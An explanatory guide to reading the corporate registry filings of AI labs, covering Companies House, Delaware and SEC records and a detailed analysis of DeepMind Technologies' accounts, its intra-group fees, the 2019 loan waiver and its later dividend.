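# Corporate registry filings of AI labs, from DeepMind's Companies House accounts to Anthropic's charter

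## Which company records exist and how to get them

A company registry is a government office that legally creates companies and keeps a file on each one. The United Kingdom's registry is Companies House. In the United States, each state runs its own, and many companies with offices elsewhere register in Delaware, where the Division of Corporations keeps the files. Securities regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), separately oversee the sale of shares to investors. Companies that build advanced AI must file documents with these offices like any other company, and the public can read most of them.

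Outsiders find these records useful mainly because filing is compulsory. An AI lab has much less choice about what it discloses in its annual accounts or the document that creates its shares than in a blog post about its finances or governance. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, files at Companies House. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, files in Delaware and, since 2026, with the SEC.

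### Finding the right company

The first step is to find the legal entity behind a lab's brand. "Google DeepMind" is the name on papers and products, but the company registered at Companies House is DeepMind Technologies Limited, number 07386350. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind's teams with Google Brain, its other AI research group. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the merger did not affect the company's operations. The accounts therefore describe one company inside Alphabet, Google's parent, not the whole lab.

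Searching by company number is safer than searching by name, because DeepMind Technologies Limited has changed its name and other companies have similar ones. It began in September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and took its present name that November, according to CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a page on a commercial site that republishes registry data. Companies House lists its immediate parent, DeepMind Holdings Limited, under the number 12181850. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a page on another such site, lists a dissolved company with the number 12182055. DeepMind Technologies' number also works in other government databases. For instance, it leads to *Published reports* (2025), a record of how quickly large UK businesses pay their suppliers, in which DeepMind reported taking 42 days on average in the second half of 2024. A number copied from DeepMind's own accounts will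 lack its leading zero.

Anthropic's full legal name is Anthropic, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this name, the state of incorporation (Delaware) and a federal tax number, 86-1696045. Delaware assigns its own file number, which UpCounsel, a legal services company, advises looking up in the state's online entity search before ordering records.

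### What each office holds

Companies House is the most generous of the three. Its website offers free copies of a company's statutory accounts, the yearly financial statements that every UK company must file. It also publishes the names of directors, the owners who control the company, and any allotment (issue) of new shares. A short code marks each type of document in the filing list:

| Code | Document |
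|---|---|
| AA | Annual accounts (AAMD for an amended set) |
| CS01 | Confirmation statement, a yearly check that the registered details are current |
| AP01, TM01 | A director's appointment or departure |
| PSC02, PSC07 | A corporate owner gaining or giving up control |
| SH01 | An allotment of shares |

Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines a person with significant control (PSC) as someone who owns or controls a company, for example by holding more than 25% of its shares or votes or by having the power to appoint and remove directors. The "person" may be another company, as in DeepMind's case.

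American labs also appear at Companies House, because their British subsidiaries have to file accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) draws on one such set. OpenAI's UK company had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards.

Delaware holds each company's charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation, which creates the company and sets its purpose, classes of shares and voting rules. The state does not collect accounts. The fee list in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* covers charters, amendments, mergers and an annual franchise tax report, a short form tied to the state's tax on companies, but has no entry for financial statements.

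The state also doesn't put the text of charters online for free. A plain copy costs $10 for the first page and $2 for each page after that. A certified copy, which the state confirms matches the document on file, costs $50 plus $2 a page. A 25-page charter would cost $58 plain or $100 certified, and service within an hour can add up to $2,500.

According to the Delaware Division of Corporations, requests go through the state's online service or by post, with a cover memo giving the sender's name and address. The division's order form, the *Certification Sheet*, has spaces for the company's name and file number and a box for "All Charter Documents". That box is the best choice because a company may rewrite its charter several times, and the older versions show what changed. A certificate of status, also $50 in its short form, confirms that the company exists and is in good standing but contains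 none of the charter's text.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports paying Delaware for copies of the company's charter and its past versions. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, later found them in a shared online folder, with the earliest dating from 2021. The folder did not include the Trust Agreement, the separate contract that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Willison also notes that Anthropic, as a for-profit company, does not file the yearly public documents that US non-profits file with the tax authority, which people who have researched OpenAI may expect to find.

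The SEC's documents are free to read in its online database, EDGAR. The most informative is the prospectus, the disclosure document for a share offering, which a US company files on Form S-1. It contains audited accounts, a description of every class of share and a long list of risks. The first public version is a draft. Anthropic's, dated 26 October 2026, had blanks for the share price and number of shares, which companies fill in through later amendments, so it is worth opening the latest one. Companies also file Form D, a brief notice of a private share sale. Once listed, they file quarterly and annual reports that include their accounts.

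### The accounting, with one invented company

Suppose a large company, Harbour, sets up a small one, Larch Labs, to do AI research. Harbour owns all the shares, which makes it the parent and Larch its subsidiary. Harbour can choose Larch's directors and take its profits as dividends. But Larch is legally a separate company with its own contracts and debts, and Harbour does not have to pay those debts unless it has promised to. Larch files its own accounts, while Harbour publishes consolidated accounts, which combine the figures for the whole group and remove any charges between its companies.

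Larch starts with £14 million in the bank. Harbour paid £10 million of that for shares, and a bank lent the other £4 million. Larch must repay the loan (debt) on a fixed date whether or not the research succeeds, but it never has to return the £10 million (equity). Harbour gets money back only from dividends, from selling its shares, or, if Larch closes, from whatever remains after its creditors are paid.

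In its first year, Larch bills Harbour £12 million for research. This is Larch's revenue, which UK accounts call turnover. Larch pays £8 million in wages and buys £4 million of computers that should last four years. Accountants spread the cost of the computers over those four years, so only £1 million counts against the first year's profit. Before tax and interest, Larch makes a profit of £3 million (12 − 8 − 1). But by December Harbour has paid only £7 million of its bill, while Larch has paid out £12 million, so Larch's cash has fallen by £5 million despite the profit.

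At the end of the year, Larch has £9 million in cash, £5 million that Harbour still owes it, and computers valued at £3 million, for total assets of £17 million. Subtracting the £4 million loan leaves equity of £13 million, which is the original £10 million plus the year's profit.

A company's profit and cash flow can differ widely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, although the company recorded a loss of about $80 billion in the same period. Anthropic had issued notes, a form of debt, and had to value them higher when its share price rose. Accountants record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. DeepMind's accounts don't allow the same comparison because they omit the cash flow statement, as UK rules permit for a subsidiary whose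 parent publishes accounts for the whole group.

Suppose an outside venture fund then pays Larch £20 million for new shares that make up a fifth of the company. Harbour's shares are common stock, the ordinary kind. The fund insists on preferred stock, which lets it either take back its £20 million before common stockholders receive anything or convert its shares into common stock if that would pay better.

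Suppose a later sale of the business leaves £30 million after the bank is repaid. The fund takes £20 million and Harbour gets £10 million, although Harbour owns four-fifths of the shares. If the sale leaves £200 million, the fund converts to common stock and takes its fifth, £40 million. Preferred and common shares in the same company can therefore be worth quite different amounts, and an American company's charter contains the terms that determine the difference.

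### Deadlines and delays

A UK private company has nine months from the end of its accounting year to deliver its accounts, according to Companies House's *Late filing penalties* (2026). A public company, which may offer its shares to the public, has six. Accounts count as delivered only when Companies House has received them in the correct format. The automatic penalty for a private company starts at £150, rises to £1,500 after six months, and doubles if the company files late two years in a row. These penalties would probably matter little to an Alphabet subsidiary, but directors have a stronger reason to file on time because failing to file is a criminal offence for which courts can fine them personally.

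DeepMind's financial year ends on 31 December, so its accounts are normally due by 30 September. A director signed the 2024 accounts on 23 July 2025 and the auditor signed on 29 July, but CompTrack dates the filing to 2 October, when the spending from January 2024 was some 21 months old. The 2019 accounts took even longer to appear. Companies House lists them under 16 December 2020, which was still on time because the government had extended the filing deadline for private companies from nine months to twelve during the pandemic.

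Accounts listed in October may still have been filed on time, because the listing seems to lag receipt by about ten days. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, was stamped by Companies House on 29 September 2023 and listed under 10 October. The next set, *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), was stamped on 27 September and listed under 7 October. DeepMind filed its 2021 accounts in September 2022 and an amended set two weeks later, so it is also worth checking for corrections. The accounts for 2025 were due on 30 September 2026.

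A company files a charter amendment whenever it wants to change the text, for example to create shares for a new group of investors, so a change can appear in the charter long before it appears in any accounts. Form D is due within 15 days of the first sale. A prospectus can remain unpublished for months because the SEC accepts confidential drafts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft, and the public version followed almost five months later, without results for the quarter that had ended in September. Mowshowitz rejects the suggestion that Anthropic was hiding those results, arguing that 26 days was too little time to prepare full statements to S-1 standard.

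### What auditors and registries check

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on them. DeepMind's auditor in 2024, Ernst & Young, charged £47,000 and concluded that the statements gave a "true and fair view", as UK law requires. Part of its work concerned recharges, which are costs that one company in a group pays and then bills to another. The firm considered the risk that managers might override the controls on recharges, reviewed the policy for pricing transactions within the group, tested the calculations and traced some transactions back to the original paperwork.

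The audit report sets out the limits of the audit firm's opinion. The firm offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that falls short of a guarantee, and looks for errors large enough to affect someone's economic decisions. The opinion covers the financial statements and their notes. The firm checks the directors' narrative at the front less thoroughly, looking at whether it matches the figures, whether it meets the legal requirements for its form, and whether it contains any misstatement that came to light during the audit. DeepMind's statement that its mission is to build AI "responsibly" is in that narrative, so an unqualified audit opinion is not evidence for it.

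Registries check filings less than most people assume. According to *Then and now* (2025), published by Companies House, the registry "generally accepted documents" with limited verification until March 2024. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it powers to query filings, reject them and remove false entries. In the first year it queried and removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications.

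Identity checks for directors and controlling owners became compulsory in November 2025. A year later about 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), and enforcement against the rest had begun. These reforms mainly target invented people and the use of other people's addresses. They make it more likely that a named director exists, but do much less to show that the figures in the accounts are right, for which readers still depend on the directors and the auditor. Many of the most important DeepMind filings, including those on its change of parent in 2019, were also filed before the reforms.

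SEC staff review a prospectus before a company can sell shares, but the agency does not vouch for its contents. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that telling investors otherwise is a crime. Similarly, a certified charter from Delaware proves what the company filed, but not that its directors follow it.

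### Where to look first

| Question | DeepMind Technologies Limited | Anthropic, PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Statutory accounts, from Companies House | Prospectus and later annual reports, from the SEC |
| Who decides? | Entries for directors and persons with significant control, from Companies House | Charter, from Delaware, and prospectus, from the SEC |
| What is it worth? | Share allotments, from Companies House, which show money paid in by the parent but no market price | Charter, for the price at which investors first bought each series of preferred stock; final prospectus, for the offer price and number of shares |

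## Reading DeepMind's annual accounts

The most useful page in DeepMind's accounts is the profit and loss account, which sets the year's income against its costs. It has about ten lines, and notes further back explain the largest of them. A reader who skips the notes might draw conclusions that the notes don't support, such as that DeepMind sells AI to customers at a growing profit, or that it cut back its research in 2024.

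### The profit and loss account, line by line

DeepMind prints its figures in thousands of pounds, so 1,325,389 means about £1.3 billion, and puts costs in brackets. Each set of accounts also repeats the previous year's figures. In DeepMind's accounts for 2024 the main lines are as follows, in millions of pounds (rounding causes small differences in the sums):

| Line | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
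| Turnover | 1,325.4 | 1,526.9 |
| Administration expenses | (1,114.3) | (1,390.6) |
| Other operating income | 6.1 | – |
| Operating profit | 217.2 | 136.2 |
| Interest receivable | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Profit before tax | 230.8 | 148.4 |
| Tax | (57.0) | (35.5) |
| Profit for the year | 173.9 | 112.9 |

DeepMind's turnover consists of fees that other Alphabet companies pay it for research and development. Revenue from Google products built on that research goes to other Alphabet companies and is not included in DeepMind's turnover.

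Administration expenses in these accounts include nearly all of DeepMind's costs, including its researchers' pay. Accounting rules let a company treat some development spending as an asset and spread the cost over several years, as the invented Larch Labs did with its computers. DeepMind reports that none of its spending qualifies, so training a model in 2024 added to that year's expenses but not to its assets. At the end of 2024, its only fixed assets were £1.2 million of goodwill (the premium paid for a business bought in the past) and £0.2 million of furniture and fittings.

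DeepMind does not explain the £6.1 million of other operating income. Most of the interest, £11.1 million, came from loans to other companies in the group.

The tax charge is close to 25% of profit, the standard UK rate, but DeepMind did not owe all of it for that year. About half, £29.2 million, is deferred tax. UK companies can set past losses against later profits, and DeepMind had recorded the expected tax saving from its old losses as an asset. Using up the losses shrinks that asset, and accountants record the reduction as a tax cost. The asset fell from £42.4 million to £13.1 million during 2024. At a 25% rate, what remains represents about £53 million of unused losses, which another year like 2024 would use up.

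### Results since 2017

The latest accounts found were for 2024. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* gives the date of the last accounts, so it is the quickest way to check for the 2025 set.

| Year | Turnover (£m) | Administration expenses (£m) | Turnover above (below) expenses | Profit (loss) for the year (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54.4 | – | – | (302.2) |
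| 2018 | 102.8 | – | – | (470.2) |
| 2019 | 265.5 | 717 | (63%) | (476.6) |
| 2020 | about 824 | 780 | about 6% | 43.8 |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 1,253.5 | 9% | 102.4 |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 1,009.6 | 7% | 60.9 |
| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 1,390.6 | 10% | 112.9 |
| 2024 | 1,325.4 | 1,114.3 | 19% | 173.9 |

The figures from 2021 onwards come from the accounts, and the earlier ones from press reports. Two Bloomberg News articles give the figures for 2017 to 2019. *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* covers 2017 and 2018, and *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) gives the turnover and loss for 2019. The expenses for 2019 and 2020 are from Analytics India Magazine, and the 2020 profit is from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. The 2020 turnover is estimated by adding expenses and profit, ignoring interest and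 tax. The 2018 accounts will fill the two gaps in the expenses column.

Anyone relying on a figure from a press report or data site should check it against the filed document. One CompTrack page gives DeepMind's 2024 turnover as both £1,325.39 million and £142.3 million, and only the larger number matches the accounts. Converting scanned accounts into text with software can also introduce errors. In one such copy of the 2022 accounts, a table gives the profit for 2021 as £402.4 million instead of £102.4 million. The correct figure matches the fall in DeepMind's accumulated losses during 2021, from £833.9 million to £731.5 million.

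ITPro describes DeepMind as having "reportedly burned through" $649 million in 2019. The figure is correct, but the wording can mislead because the sum is the year's accounting loss converted into dollars. About £452 million of the loss was the gap between turnover and administration expenses. The remaining £25 million was interest, tax and other items, including interest on a loan whose repayment Alphabet later waived.

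The most striking change in the table came in 2020, when DeepMind's turnover covered all of its administration expenses, up from 37% in 2019. Expenses rose by only £63 million that year, while turnover rose by more than £550 million. According to ITPro, DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump.

DeepMind may have moved researchers from its own projects to work that Google wanted, or Alphabet may have started paying for research that DeepMind had previously funded itself. A large expansion of DeepMind's work is less likely, because costs would have risen much more. The extra money came from other Alphabet companies, so the move into profit isn't evidence that outside customers had begun to buy DeepMind's research.

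### How the group sets DeepMind's profit

DeepMind's fee depends on an agreement within the group. In its accounts for 2022, DeepMind said it charged a margin on the expenses of doing the work. Accountants call this a cost-plus arrangement, in which the customer pays the supplier's costs plus a percentage.

In its accounts for 2023, DeepMind dropped the reference to expenses and wrote only that it "incorporates a margin in the calculation of its service fees". It repeated that sentence for 2024. This may have been just a rewording, but readers can't confirm from the two latest sets of accounts that the fee still follows costs. DeepMind also records its turnover using financial results "as agreed between parties", and estimates any variable part of the price by taking the most likely amount.

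Harbour and Larch Labs, the invented parent and subsidiary, show how an agreement like this affects reported profit. Larch made £3 million before interest and tax on the £12 million it billed Harbour. If they had agreed on a price of £15 million for the same research, Larch's profit would have doubled to £6 million and Harbour's would have been £3 million lower. The group's total profit before tax would have been the same.

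DeepMind's turnover exceeded its administration expenses by £136 million in 2023 (10% of those expenses) and by £211 million in 2024 (19%). At the 2023 percentage, the 2024 excess would have been about £109 million, so the wider margin added roughly £100 million to that year's profit before tax. Without it, DeepMind would have reported a lower operating profit than in 2023, because its costs had fallen.

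These percentages may differ from the rate in the contract, because Alphabet might pay a margin on some of DeepMind's costs and simply reimburse the rest. As a percentage of staff and related costs alone, the excess was 11% in 2021, 12% in 2022, 16% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. The margin grew in 2024 on either measure, so a constant rate on either set of costs doesn't fit the four years. The accounts don't show whether the group agreed a new rate, changed which costs carry a margin or corrected the fees for earlier years.

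Alphabet can't set the margin freely, because tax law in the UK and most other large economies requires companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would charge. Otherwise a group could move its profits to wherever tax is lowest. These "transfer pricing" rules are why DeepMind has a written pricing policy for its auditor to review. They tie the margin to commercial prices only approximately, since few independent companies sell research like DeepMind's under contract. DeepMind also discloses that tax authorities are reviewing some past years and that it could owe more tax as a result, but it doesn't identify the issue or the amount.

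Alphabet's consolidated accounts leave out the fee and most of DeepMind's expenses, because both are payments within the group. The remaining expenses are payments to people and businesses outside Alphabet, mainly wages. DeepMind's expenses are a better starting point than its profit for estimating how much Alphabet spends on AI research, although they too have gaps.

### Why costs fell in 2024 while staff costs rose

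Administration expenses fell by £276 million in 2024, or about a fifth. A reader might take this as a sign that Alphabet was shrinking its London lab. The note on operating profit points the other way. It gives a separate figure for "staff costs and other related costs", and subtracting that from the total shows how much DeepMind spent on everything else:

| Year | Staff and related costs (£m) | All other costs (£m) | Administration expenses (£m) |
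|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 969 | 284 | 1,254 |
| 2022 | 595 | 415 | 1,010 |
| 2023 | 826 | 564 | 1,391 |
| 2024 | 1,012 | 102 | 1,114 |

Staff and related costs rose by £186 million in 2024, or 22%, to their highest level in the four years. All other costs combined fell by £462 million, which accounts for the entire decrease in total costs. Emissions from business travel and commuting also rose by about a third, which DeepMind attributed mainly to more travel. This is weak evidence, but like the rise in staff costs, it is hard to reconcile with a shrinking lab.

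The directors attributed the lower expenses to "a reduction in recharges from group undertakings". This explanation could mislead, because the staff line also consists entirely of recharges, from the other Alphabet companies that employ the people who work for DeepMind, and those recharges went up. The reduction must therefore have been in other recharges, which the directors did not name.

The directors' explanations for earlier years were incomplete too. For 2023 they attributed a £381 million rise in expenses to staff costs, which accounted for only £232 million of it. In 2022 staff costs fell by £375 million and other costs rose by £131 million, but the directors mentioned only the fall.

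The higher staff figure doesn't prove that DeepMind had more researchers in 2024. It includes "other related costs" as well as pay, so Alphabet could have moved some items into it from elsewhere, which would exaggerate both the rise in staff costs and the fall in other costs. Pay can also change while headcount stays the same, especially when much of it is in shares. Staff and related costs fell by 39% in 2022, which the directors attributed partly to lower stock-based compensation.

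DeepMind does not publish a headcount, since on paper other companies employ its workforce, so calculating its average cost per person requires a number from outside the accounts. OpenAI's UK subsidiary publishes its headcount, which allowed Ingham to calculate the average there. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported about 1,000 DeepMind employees and £468 million of staff and related costs in 2019, or £468,000 each. But the 1,000 people were spread around the world, while the costs were for the UK company alone. The cost figure is also uncertain, as ITPro later put it at £473 million.

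### Where the computing costs fall

Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computing, so it matters whether these accounts include the cost. DeepMind gives no figure for it, but several details in the accounts together suggest that the UK company neither owns nor runs the machines.

DeepMind's information technology equipment originally cost £709,000 and had a book value of zero by the end of 2024. The company bought no such equipment in 2022, 2023 or 2024. It bought 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts. That is plausible for large offices, but a big AI data centre can draw a hundred times as much. Energy use appeared to fall by almost a third in 2023, but DeepMind explained that it had replaced estimates with actual readings, so yearly changes in this figure are not a guide to its computing either.

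DeepMind doesn't seem to rent much computing from outside companies. In its latest supplier-payment figures in *Published reports*, it reported paying invoices worth about £15 million in the first half of 2026. Even if it spent that much on computing every half-year, the total would be about £30 million a year, compared with expenses of more than £1 billion.

Other Alphabet companies own the data centres, and they can bill DeepMind for using them or bear the cost themselves. DeepMind has paid at least some of this cost in the past. Reporting on the 2020 accounts, Analytics India Magazine listed "technical infrastructure" first among the reasons for that year's higher expenses, ahead of staff costs, and said it ran mostly on Google's systems. The directors don't mention technical infrastructure in their explanations for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

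Lower charges for computing are thus the most obvious explanation for the £462 million fall in other costs in 2024. Alphabet may have stopped billing DeepMind for some of its computing, or lowered the price. Either change could have happened without the researchers using fewer machines. But the accounts don't confirm that computing was responsible, and the UK's tax credit for research spending is another possible explanation. The 2024 accounts are the first to list DeepMind's estimate of this credit as a significant uncertainty, but DeepMind doesn't disclose the amount or the line in which it appears. If it deducted the credit from administration expenses, it spent more on other costs than the £102 million in the accounts.

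Unless computing charges are included in the staff line or offset by a credit, DeepMind paid at most about £102 million for computing in 2024 and £564 million in 2023. A lab that helps to build Google's Gemini models probably needs more than £102 million of computing a year, so other Alphabet companies probably paid for most of it in 2024. Comparing DeepMind's expenses with those of an independent lab, which has to pay for all its own computing, would make DeepMind look much cheaper to run than it is.

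### What the accounts leave out

Many of the gaps result from lawful exemptions. DeepMind can omit a cash flow statement under Financial Reporting Standard 101 (FRS 101), the "Reduced Disclosure Framework", which also exempts subsidiaries like DeepMind from a range of other disclosures. The reasoning is that investors can look at the parent's accounts instead. Alphabet's consolidated accounts are useful to someone deciding whether to buy Alphabet shares, but they don't help someone interested in DeepMind because they combine the lab with everything else the group does.

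| What is missing | Why | What readers cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow statement | FRS 101 exemption | When Alphabet paid DeepMind's fees, and how much cash went in and out |
| Individual transactions with wholly owned Alphabet companies | FRS 101 exemption | Which company pays the fees, and which ones bill DeepMind and for what |
| Breakdown of turnover | Exemption in the UK's 2008 accounting regulations | How the fees divide between types of work or countries |
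| Costs by project | Not a required disclosure | How much went on Gemini, on scientific work or on safety research |
| Research by other Alphabet companies | The accounts cover one legal entity | The cost of Google DeepMind as a whole |

The balance sheet only partly makes up for the missing cash flow statement. Alphabet pools its subsidiaries' cash, so money DeepMind has placed in the pool appears as a debt the group owes it. The line "amounts owed by other group undertakings" rose from £332 million to £459 million in 2024. Some of that is pooled cash and some may be unpaid fees or loans, but DeepMind doesn't separate them.

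DeepMind still gives yearly totals for its transactions with other group companies, namely fees, staff recharges, interest on its loans to them and any dividend. Under the exemption, it leaves out the names and terms behind those totals. An outsider can see that Alphabet companies paid £1,325 million for research in 2024, but not whether the payer was Google's main American company or another subsidiary, nor what it received in return.

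The 2008 regulations normally require a company of this size to break down its turnover by type of business and geographical market, but directors may leave this out if they believe publishing it would seriously harm the company's interests. DeepMind cites the regulations each year when it omits the breakdown, but doesn't describe the harm.

DeepMind Technologies' accounts cover only one legal entity, and this limit could become more important in the next few years. The company has no branches outside the UK, and researchers elsewhere appear in its accounts only if another Alphabet company bills it for their work. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported in August that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, that Koray Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had moved there, and that some London staff were leaving.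 If many researchers follow, the UK company's staff recharges will probably fall, and its turnover with them, even if Alphabet spends more on AI. The accounts for 2026, the first to cover that period, will be due in September 2027.

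## Tracing how Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses

DeepMind lost £1,249 million between 2017 and 2019. It covered the losses with loans from another company in the Alphabet group, which later gave up its right to repayment, and with a large issue of shares. The profit and loss account gives the size of the losses, but the funding is recorded in the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes on a given day, and in the statement of changes in equity, which explains how the owners' stake changed during the year.

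### The debt at the end of 2018

DeepMind owed £1.04 billion at the end of 2018, including £883 million to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. Both City A.M. and Bloomberg News said the debt was due in 2019.

The 2018 loans may have been listed as due within a year because of accounting rules rather than a repayment deadline. A company has to list a debt this way unless it has an unconditional right to put off payment for at least twelve months. The rule covers any loan that the lender can call in at any time, even if nobody expects the lender to do so. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind listed £118 million owed to other Alphabet companies as due within a year and described it as repayable on demand. The 2018 loans may have had similar terms.

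In 2019 Google Ireland Holdings, an Irish-registered Alphabet company, waived about £1.1 billion of loans and interest owed by DeepMind. The waiver became public in December 2020 with DeepMind's 2019 accounts. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020) described the lender as Alphabet's "Google Ireland unit".

The amount waived was over £200 million more than DeepMind had owed Alphabet a year earlier, so DeepMind probably borrowed more during 2019. The waived amount was also nearly three times the £400 million Google paid for the company in 2014.

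### How a waived loan becomes equity

Bookkeepers record every transaction as two matching changes. When a company repays a loan, its debt and its cash both fall. When a lender waives the loan, the debt falls but the cash stays where it is, so something else has to change. DeepMind's entry for the waiver would have looked like this:

| Item in DeepMind's books | Change (£m) |
|---|---|
| Loans and interest owed to Google Ireland Holdings | −1,114.8 |
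| Capital contribution (part of equity) | +1,114.8 |
| Income | none |
| Cash | none |

A capital contribution is value that an owner gives a company without taking shares or a debt in return. DeepMind's balance sheet listed a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million at the start of 2021 and the same amount at the end of 2024. This is so close to the reported size of the waiver that the waiver almost certainly accounts for all of it.

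When an owner forgives a loan to its company, accountants treat the waiver as the owner putting more money into the business. If an unrelated bank had forgiven the loan, DeepMind would normally have recorded a gain in its profit and loss account. The 2019 result confirms that DeepMind did not count the waiver as income. It reported a loss of £477 million, but would otherwise have reported a profit of about £640 million.

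Larch Labs, the invented subsidiary, ended its first year with a £4 million bank loan and equity of £13 million. Suppose its parent, Harbour, had made the loan instead of the bank and then waived it on the last day of the year. The waiver would raise Larch's equity to £17 million without changing its cash or profit. Harbour's consolidated accounts, which leave out dealings between its own companies, wouldn't change.

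When Alphabet waived the £1.1 billion in loans in 2019, DeepMind had already received the cash from them and used it to cover its losses. The waiver was therefore not £1.1 billion of new spending by Alphabet. Adding up the loans, the waiver and the losses would count much of the same money three times.

The £1,114.8 million capital contribution in DeepMind's accounts is the amount its owners put in. DeepMind spent much of that money years ago, and its total assets at the end of 2024 were only £687 million.

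### The shares issued in October 2019

The waiver was only part of the support. DeepMind's accumulated deficit, the running total of its past losses and dividends minus its past profits, was £833.9 million at the start of 2021. But it had lost £1,249.0 million from 2017 to 2019 and earned back only £43.8 million in 2020. Even if it had made no losses before 2017, the deficit should have been about £1,205 million. At least £371 million of losses had therefore been removed from the total. The waiver can't explain this, because DeepMind records the capital contribution on a separate line.

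DeepMind's filings at Companies House suggest how Alphabet covered the lab's losses. DeepMind filed a notice of a share allotment dated 24 October 2019. Four days later it filed the papers for a capital reduction, which lets a company cancel some or all of its share capital and set the cancelled amount against past losses to shrink its deficit.

The filing list records the allotment but not its amount. CompTrack lists it as 5.25 billion shares for £525 million, or 10 pence each. CompTrack is not always reliable, but this number fits the accounts well. Setting £525 million against the deficit would fill the £371 million gap and leave about £154 million for losses made before 2017, which is plausible for a company that lost £302 million in 2017 alone. The allotment form should confirm the amount.

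The accounts since 2021 don't show whether DeepMind's parent paid for these shares in cash or by cancelling a debt, and they contain hardly any trace of the shares. DeepMind now has a single share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, which rounds to zero in the accounts. A reader who looked only at the latest balance sheet would see the £1.1 billion waiver but miss the share issue.

### The deficit and the 2023 dividend

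DeepMind has made a profit every year since 2020, yet its deficit grew in 2023. The statements of changes in equity in the accounts for 2023 and 2024 explain why:

| | £m |
|---|---|
| Deficit at 1 January 2023 | (670.6) |
| Profit for 2023 | 112.9 |
| Dividend paid in 2023 | (175.0) |
| Deficit at 31 December 2023 | (732.6) |
| Profit for 2024 | 173.9 |
| Deficit at 31 December 2024 | (558.8) |

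The dividend was larger than the year's profit. Without it, the deficit at the end of 2024 would have been £383.8 million.

Under the Companies Act 2006, a UK company can pay dividends only from its accumulated realised profits, minus its accumulated realised losses, so it may seem odd that a company with a deficit of £671 million could pay its owner anything. A realised profit is, roughly, one the company has received in cash or in a form that is reasonably certain to become cash.

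The legal test for dividends covers all of a company's qualifying reserves, wherever they appear on the balance sheet. Guidance from the UK's accountancy institutes generally treats an owner's release of a debt as a realised profit, even though it never passes through the profit and loss account. On that basis, DeepMind could subtract its £670.6 million deficit from its £1,114.8 million capital contribution, leaving about £444 million available for dividends at the start of 2023.

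The waiver of DeepMind's £1.1 billion loan in 2019 probably made the 2023 dividend possible. This is an inference, because DeepMind doesn't state the legal basis for the dividend. But without the waiver, DeepMind would have had a deficit and nothing to set against it, and it is hard to see what else could have supported the payment.

DeepMind describes the capital contribution as "irrevocable, non-refundable and unconditional in all respects", so its owner cannot demand the money back. But DeepMind's directors can pay a dividend, and Companies House records that its immediate parent, DeepMind Holdings Limited, has the right to appoint and remove those directors. The £175 million dividend equalled about 16% of the amount waived. By the same calculation, DeepMind could have paid out up to £556 million more at the end of 2024, although it paid no dividend that year and the directors did not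 propose one.

DeepMind has also gone from being a net borrower within Alphabet to being a net lender. At the end of 2024, other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million and it owed them £118 million. The difference of £341 million was up from £181 million two years earlier.

### Whether the waiver was a rescue

Bloomberg wrote that the waiver was meant to help cover DeepMind's losses. CFO, a business publication, described it as part of a heavy subsidy and quoted Business Insider's view that DeepMind showed little sign of making a profit soon. DeepMind reported its first profit in its next accounts, for 2020.

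This interpretation has some merit. The later accounts imply that DeepMind's assets exceeded its debts by about £237 million at the end of 2019. Without the waiver, its debts would have exceeded its assets by about £878 million. An independent company in that position would have needed new investors, or lenders willing to wait for repayment, to survive.

But DeepMind's largest lender was also part of Alphabet and could have left the loans in place for as long as Alphabet wished. Bloomberg also reported that DeepMind's parent had agreed to keep funding it for at least a year after the accounts were approved. With that promise, DeepMind could have kept operating without a waiver, as it had in 2018, when it lost almost as much.

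The lender's accounts suggest another reason for the timing. Google Ireland Holdings had no employees but had turnover of $26.5 billion and a profit of $13.7 billion in 2019. It paid no corporation tax because it was tax resident in Bermuda, where the standard rate was zero. Ireland had closed this arrangement to new companies and given existing ones until the end of 2020 to stop using it. Google Ireland Holdings was due to become tax resident in Ireland on 1 January 2021.

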